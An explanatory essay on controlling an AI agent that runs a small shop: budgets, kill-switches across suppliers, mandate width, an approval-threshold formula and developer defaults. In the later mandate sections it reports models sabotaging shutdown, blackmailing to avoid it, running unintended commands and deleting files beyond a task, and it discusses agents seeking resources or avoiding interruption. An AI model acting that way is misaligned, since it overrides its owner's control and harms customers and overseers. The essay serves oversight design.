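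| Event | What returns to her | What the agent keeps doing |
|---|---|---|
| Spending reaches $400 of the $500 daily total | All further purchases | Answering buyers |
| The marketplace records two sales below cost | Pricing | Selling at the last prices she approved |
| Refunds reach 5 percent of a week's sales | New listings | Filling existing orders |
| The provider changes the underlying model | Anything that costs money | Drafting orders for her to approve |

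In each case, the agent continues some of its work, because stopping everything would leave customers waiting for goods they have paid for. If she is asleep when control reverts, the decisions in the middle column have to wait for her.

As with activity records, she should get these figures directly from the marketplace and the payment firm where she can. Some signals are noisy. A shop with 20 sales a week reaches the 5 percent limit after a single refund, which may be bad luck. Kaplan and Stromberg found that contracts in volatile industries relied less on fixed performance targets and more on whether the founder stayed with the company, which partly depends on the board's judgement. The owner of a small shop might similarly treat one refund as a reason to look at the listing before she changes the agent's powers.

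She also needs a rule for when the agent regains its powers, such as after a week without another sale below cost. Otherwise, a single bad day could leave her doing the agent's work indefinitely.

### Budgets for computing power

Budgets for language models are often measured in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a report from late 2025 about two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team running them found out from a bill for $47,000. A limit of $500 a day would have kept the bill to about $5,500.

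Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a written contract that limits tokens, time, money and tool use. It also includes a test of success and a list of events that end the work. They tried parts of this proposal in four experiments.

| Task | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programming problems | Up to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, or unlimited tokens and six rounds | 90 percent fewer tokens with the limits; 53 percent of problems solved, compared with 60 percent |
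| Reports on 50 topics | Three agents sharing a fixed budget, or three without limits | No breach of the rule that the agents' budgets must fit within the total; one agent overspent its own share |
| 50 logic puzzles | Three settings for time and reasoning effort | 70 percent solved with the least time and effort, 86 percent with the most |
| 24 urgent public messages | Limits on rounds and a quality target, or neither | 23 percent fewer tokens and no significant difference in quality; one agent without limits never submitted its message |

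The token limit itself probably accounts for little of the saving on the programming problems. The agents with limits used about 3,500 tokens on average, far below the 50,000 allowed, so the cap on rounds and the budget reminders probably mattered more. These agents also solved five fewer problems, which could be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss of quality.

The agent that exceeded its budget in the second experiment was allowed 40,000 tokens and used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software can count the tokens a request uses only after the model has finished answering. It can refuse the next request, but Ye and Tan note that stopping one partway would need support from the model's provider. The shopkeeper should therefore set the cutoff for new requests below the actual spending limit. If one request can cost up to $5 and ten agents may be working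 at once, a firm limit of $500 means refusing new requests once the bill reaches $450.

The total also depends on the number of agents. If an agent with a $500 limit creates ten sub-agents and gives each its own $500 limit, the sub-agents can spend $5,000 between them. Ye and Tan's rule prevents this by requiring sub-agents to share the original budget.

The experiments tested how much agents used, but an agent can stay within its token limit and still do the wrong job. A dollar budget also doesn't limit the use of computers the shopkeeper has already paid for, so she still needs the list of approved programs or fixed hours of use.

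### Who can stop the computers

The shop's agent may run its own software on machines she rents from the cloud host and use a language model that runs on servers the model developer controls. The next table assumes this arrangement.

| Who | How they can stop the work | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper | End the programs on her rented computers and cancel the agent's keys | A request the model is already answering, or programs on computers the agent has rented elsewhere |
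| The cloud host | Shut down the rented computers | Work the agent has sent to other companies |
| The model developer | Refuse further requests to the model | Programs the agent has already started |

No single party can be sure of stopping everything. If the developer cuts off the model during an advertising campaign, a simple program that the agent wrote earlier may keep buying advertisements, so the shopkeeper has to cancel the spending mandate too.

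The three also have different reasons to act. A cloud host that charges by the hour and a developer that charges by the token both earn money while the agent works, even if the work is useless to her. They have more reason to step in if she stops paying or the agent harms somebody else. She bears the cost of wasted work, so she should be able to stop it without asking either of them.

AI agents have already used computing resources in ways their tasks did not require. For example, Anthropic found Claude models running unintended commands on a server.

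It would help to rent the computers in her own name and keep the agent from opening accounts with other hosts. She could also set the machines to shut down every evening unless she extends the session, so that control reverts to her even if she forgets to check.

### When a supplier suspends the service or changes the model

The power to stop an agent also gives suppliers a way to hold up the shopkeeper. Suppose her agent earns the shop $400 a day in December, and she would need ten days to get another working. If a supplier suspends the service and asks for a higher fee, she stands to lose $4,000. If they split the gain from resuming equally, she pays $2,000.

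A backup agent she has already tested might be ready in two days. That would reduce her possible loss to $800 and the payment to $400, a saving of $1,600. If she puts the chance of such a demand at one in ten each year, protection against it is worth only about $160 a year. The backup would save her more, $3,200, in an accidental failure that lasted ten days.

A large supplier probably has little interest in singling out one small shop. It is more likely to raise prices or replace a model for all its customers at once. It may have a good reason to replace the model, such as fixing a security problem, but the instructions she spent months refining to correct the old model's mistakes may not work as well with the new one. The contract may not promise that any particular model will remain available. If she expects frequent changes, she has less reason to refine the instructions, even if nobody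 is trying to exploit her.

She could ask for 90 days' notice and access to the old version during that time. She could also save a few dozen past cases, such as a late delivery or an order for an unusual number of pans, along with the decisions she wanted. Testing the new version on these cases may reveal some of its mistakes before she gives it a spending mandate.

Asking suppliers to give up the right to suspend altogether would be unwise. If the agent starts attacking other computers, the cloud host and the developer need to stop it at once, perhaps before they can reach her. Her contract could treat emergencies as Zhang and Xu suggest for platforms, but require notice before a suspension over fees. It should also let her download her records and instructions during a suspension, so that the supplier cannot pressure her by withholding them.

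She could avoid depending on the developer by running a downloadable model on computers she rents. Nobody could then replace the model without her consent, although the cloud host could still shut down the machines. But she would have to maintain the system herself, and the developer could no longer cut off the model if something went wrong and she failed to notice.

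## Choosing how wide an agent's mandate should be

Limits on access and money restrict how an agent works, but the shopkeeper still has to tell it what to work on. She can name a deliverable, such as forty product descriptions, or an aim, such as higher profit. The property-rights theory helps with this choice, but only part of it applies to an AI agent.

### Which parts of the theory apply to an agent

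In their argument about investment, Grossman and Hart consider people and firms. A mine's manager works harder as an owner because she would keep more if bargaining broke down. Nobody has shown that an AI system works harder when ownership improves its bargaining position. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that most people dislike work, whereas developers can, at least in principle, design an agent's rewards so that it does not shirk. The agents in Yao and colleagues' games responded to profit, but the researchers had told them to maximise it.

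A narrow mandate therefore does less harm with an agent than with an employee, who tries less hard if he expects interference. It may still discourage the provider's engineers, and the shopkeeper may put less effort into briefing an agent she rarely allows to do much.

The argument about gaps in contracts applies almost unchanged to an agent's instructions. Unless something stops the agent, whoever acts first decides what the instructions leave open. Suppose a competitor offers $500 for the shop's customer list, and losing the list would cost the shopkeeper $3,000. She would refuse the offer if the agent brought it to her, but if the agent accepts it overnight, she is $2,500 worse off and has nothing left to renegotiate.

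An agent that stops to ask its principal restores the bargaining stage the theory relies on. The width of a mandate in practice depends largely on when the agent has to ask.

### Three mandates for the shop

The shopkeeper owns the assets under all three of these mandates, but she does not control them equally well.

| Mandate | Who decides unlisted matters | What she gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
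| A bounded deliverable: describe 40 pans and save the texts as drafts | The shopkeeper, except for details of the writing | Work she can check before anyone sees it | The agent ignores anything she did not think to ask for |
| An open-ended aim with her assets under her control: find ways to raise profit, and get approval for any new use of an asset | The shopkeeper, choosing among the agent's proposals | Ideas she would not have had | Requests pile up, and she stops reading them |
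| An open-ended aim with broad access: raise profit, using the account, card, keys, computers and customer list | The agent in practice, although she keeps the right | Speed, and no requests to answer | She learns of a bad decision after it has happened |

A bounded deliverable limits the goal but not the means. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The task was small, but the assistant had access to everything on the desktop. The shopkeeper should therefore limit the agent's access as well as its task. She also needs to read the drafts, because the agent might call a pan oven-safe without checking.

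A shop owner who keeps control of her assets is still exposed to bad use of the powers she grants an agent. Suppose she lets the agent set any price above cost. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites laboratory experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and a study that found the same in a real market. Such prices benefit the shop at its customers' expense, so neither a spending limit nor an alarm for sales below cost would detect them.

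Broad access makes the most sense where little can go wrong, such as in a trial storefront with $300 in it and no customer records. The agent can try things there that the shopkeeper would never have listed, and she can then decide which to allow in the real shop.

### When the agent should ask

An open-ended mandate needs a rule for when the agent must check with her. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's choice is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of asking. If asking would prevent the mistake, the agent should ask when

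$$pL>c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad L>\frac{c}{p}$$

If the agent has a 4 percent chance of choosing wrongly and asking costs $5, it should ask whenever the possible loss is above $5/0.04 = $125. It can buy $60 of nonreturnable pan lids without asking, because the expected loss is $2.40. It should ask before placing a $400 order, which has an expected loss of $16.

The cost of asking includes whatever she loses while the agent waits. If there is an even chance that she loses a $20 bargain in that time, the cost rises from $5 to $15 and the threshold rises to $375. Her answers may also be wrong. If she catches only half of the agent's mistakes, asking prevents half of the expected loss, and the original threshold doubles to $250. If she approves everything without reading it, asking is never worth the cost.

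A rule of this kind has some experimental support. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a fact-checking experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky in which letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough was close to optimal. In fact-checking, researchers can compare an AI's confidence with the right answers, but a shopkeeper may never find out whether a different supplier would have been better.

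When a person and an agent both review a decision, the order of their reviews also matters. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by Zhong (2025) in which everyone knows the right action, but each reviewer may correct an error or introduce a new one. The reviewer with the higher ratio of correction rate to new-error rate should go last. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent corrects 90 percent of errors but spoils 10 percent of correct work, while the shopkeeper corrects 60 percent and spoils 2 percent. Her ratio is 30 and the agent's is 9, so she should go last. If a fifth of the work starts out wrong, 5.8 percent is wrong at the end when she goes last, compared with 10 percent when the agent does. If the agent spoiled less correct work, it could be the better one to go last.

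### How the asking rule can fail

The rule treats each decision separately, which is a mistake when errors are correlated. Suppose the agent is about to answer 1,000 customers about a new returns policy. Each wrong answer would cost $20, and each question the agent asks costs $5. With a 4 percent chance of error, the expected loss on each reply is 80 cents, so the agent never asks. If the errors were independent, about 40 replies would be wrong and cost $800, far less than the $5,000 cost of checking them all. But the 4 percent may instead be the chance that the agent has misread the policy, in which case every reply is wrong and the loss is $20,000. The expected loss is still $800, but a single $5 question could prevent it.

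The agent should therefore apply the rule to every decision that depends on the same assumption. It may not notice how many there are, because the assumptions that people and software rely on are rarely listed.

Copies of one agent may also make the same mistake in many firms at once, so that the mistakes do not average out, as *An Economy of AI Agents* warns. Its example is the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse. If 5,000 shops used the same agent and one error cost each of them $100, the shops would lose $500,000 in total, but no agent would ask because $100 is below the threshold. The provider is better placed than any single shopkeeper to look for such errors.

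The rule also requires somebody to know the loss. Suppose 99 in 100 mistakes with customer records cost $50 and the other costs $50,000. The average is $549.50, well above the threshold, but an agent that has seen only ordinary mistakes would estimate $50 and go ahead. The estimate should also include losses to other people. Otherwise, the agent might email every customer's address to a delivery company because a leak would do the shop little harm, even if it harmed the customers a lot.

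Finally, the agent may misjudge its own reliability. If it thinks it is wrong 4 percent of the time but is actually wrong 20 percent of the time, it should ask about any decision with a possible loss above $25, but it will ask only when the possible loss is above $125. Relying on the agent to ask is especially unlikely to catch misunderstandings, because an agent that has misread its aim sees no reason to ask.

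The shopkeeper can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of the decisions the agent made without asking. She needs a large sample, because even if she found no mistakes in 50 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be almost 6 percent. If she cannot undo a decision or cap its cost, requiring approval every time is safer than trusting the calculation.

### The defaults developers set

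If the shopkeeper gives no rule, the agent does what the model developer trained it to do. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a case, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and less on fixed rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character.

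| Matter | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Follow the intent behind an instruction, and do not get around a restriction by delegating | Stay within what the people in charge have asked for and authorised |
| Side effects | Get explicit and specific permission for large ones | Prefer reversible choices, and take special care before destructive actions |
| Acquiring resources | Do not accumulate computing power, data or credentials as a goal of its own (2025 version) | Do not seek power in unauthorised ways |
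| Pausing | Obey an authorised instruction to pause or stop | Do not undermine people's ability to stop the model; look for ways to ask a question while continuing other work |

OpenAI's rule on side effects comes closest to assigning a residual right. According to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the rule covers burdens on the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, and effects on other people that are worse than social norms allow. The instruction "Raise profit" does not explicitly or specifically authorize selling the customer list, so a model that followed the rule would ask first. Buying garden furniture to resell is less clear, because a shopkeeper who wants more profit presumably expects to spend some money.

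OpenAI ranks its rules by who may override them, and the October version also moved this rule from the highest level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the level of user defaults. In the 2025 version, both users and developers who build products on the model can override a user default, and users may never see the developer's instructions. Mowshowitz writes that the basic hierarchy has not changed. If so, the agent provider could remove the shopkeeper's protection without telling her. Mowshowitz regrets the rule's move but also reports an assessment by the AI model Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The shopkeeper should still ask the provider which side effects its hidden instructions allow.

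OpenAI made cooperation with human oversight a separate rule at the highest level. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model must let authorised people monitor, correct, replace and stop it, even when it is confident they are wrong. It should also treat its side effects as real, even if signs suggest the task is only a test. If the training works, that would address one cause of the incidents in which models went beyond simulated networks.

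Some of the new examples concern conflicts within a person's own instructions. In one, a user who earlier asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering it at once and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. If the shopkeeper forbade sales below cost in March and asked the shop's agent in December to clear old stock at any price, the agent could likewise ask whether the shopkeeper meant to make an exception.

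These defaults have gaps too. Mowshowitz complains that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, find little independent guidance on writing such documents and list eight open problems. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. The developer's defaults therefore help where the shopkeeper forgot to give an instruction, but they are a poor substitute for giving the agent a credential that does not permit the damaging action.

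### How much freedom people give agents

The best data on what users allow agents to do come from programming. Anthropic studied the use of its programming agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in.

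The agent also worked alone for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

These figures come from a company studying its own product, and they are almost a year old, so the models and people's habits have probably changed. Programmers can also usually test code and restore an earlier version, so stepping in late is much safer for them than for someone whose agent handles customer records.

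Convenience may widen an agent's access even when nobody decides that it should. *Narrow and high* (Saxton, 2026) describes an audit of Saxton's own multi-agent system, in which only one of 17 connections between agents and other software met the standard Saxton had written for them. The rest had gone back to using a shell, a program that can run almost any command on a computer, because allowing a command was always quicker than building a limited tool. This is one person's home system, but Saxton cares about access and had written down a standard. A busy shopkeeper would probably drift at least as far, and could end up with the broad-access mandate after choosing the cautious one.

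### The case for a wide mandate

A narrow mandate stops an agent from acting on good ideas as well as bad ones. Some of what the shopkeeper cannot foresee will be opportunities. A rival may run out of cast-iron pans on a Saturday night, or a supplier may offer returned stock at half price until noon. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI argues that a model that only follows instructions literally fails in the cases its users did not fully anticipate, which is where its abilities are most needed.

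Property-rights theory offers some support for a wide mandate. Under the theory, control should generally go to the party whose decisions on matters the contract leaves unspecified are more important. An agent that follows hundreds of prices around the clock may make better decisions about stock than someone who looks at them on Sunday evening.

Constant requests for approval may not make the shop much safer either. A shopkeeper who gets 60 requests a day will soon approve them by reflex, and the one dangerous request will look like the rest. If she got only three a day, she might read them properly.

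The cost of interruptions adds up. Suppose the agent faces 20 unlisted choices a day. Each is worth $10 if it chooses well and costs $50 if it chooses badly, which happens 4 percent of the time. If it acts alone, the shop's expected gain is 20 × (9.60 − 2) = $152 a day. If it asks every time, answering takes $100 worth of her time, and perhaps three of the opportunities disappear before she replies. Even if she catches every mistake, the shop is left with 17 × 9.60 − 100 = $63.20. The wide mandate earns more than twice as much, a difference of more than $32,000 over a year.

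A shop that insists on approving everything may also lose business to one that doesn't. This argument will probably grow stronger as agents become more reliable, because a lower *p* raises the threshold for asking.

### The case against a wide mandate

The calculation above leaves out rare disasters. If the agent also had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of causing a $100,000 loss, the expected cost would be $100 a day, and the wide mandate would earn only $52 a day, less than if the agent asked every time. The shopkeeper could take a long time to discover this danger, because there is about a 90 percent chance that nothing would go wrong in the first 100 days. By then, the shopkeeper might feel confident enough to widen the mandate further.

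An open-ended aim also gives an agent reasons to do things nobody asked for, such as acquiring money, computing power and access, or avoiding interruption, because these help with almost any aim. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. These were older models in artificial settings, and developers have since trained against such behaviour. A bounded task gives an agent much less reason to resist shutdown, because its work ends when the task is finished.

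Some of the risk falls on other people, such as customers whose records leak or who pay more because pricing programs keep prices high. A shopkeeper who weighs only her own gains and losses will give the agent too wide a mandate, much as a contractor cuts costs too far when someone else bears the loss of quality.

However, the shop can get most of the benefit of a wide mandate without giving the agent access to everything. Suppose only one of the 20 daily choices could lead to the $100,000 loss. If the agent asks about that one and decides the rest alone, the shop can expect about $148 a day instead of $152, but the shopkeeper can refuse the disastrous choice. Avoiding an expected loss of $100 is well worth giving up $4 a day.

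The owner cannot list every dangerous choice in advance, but she can sort her assets by whether she could undo a mistake and whether she knows the most she could lose. The agent could then have wide freedom over draft listings and returnable stock, and a limited budget for advertising. It would need her approval for any new use of the customer list, any new credential and any computer rented outside her own account. If it is unclear whether a new opportunity needs approval, the agent should ask, and her answer can become part of its instructions.
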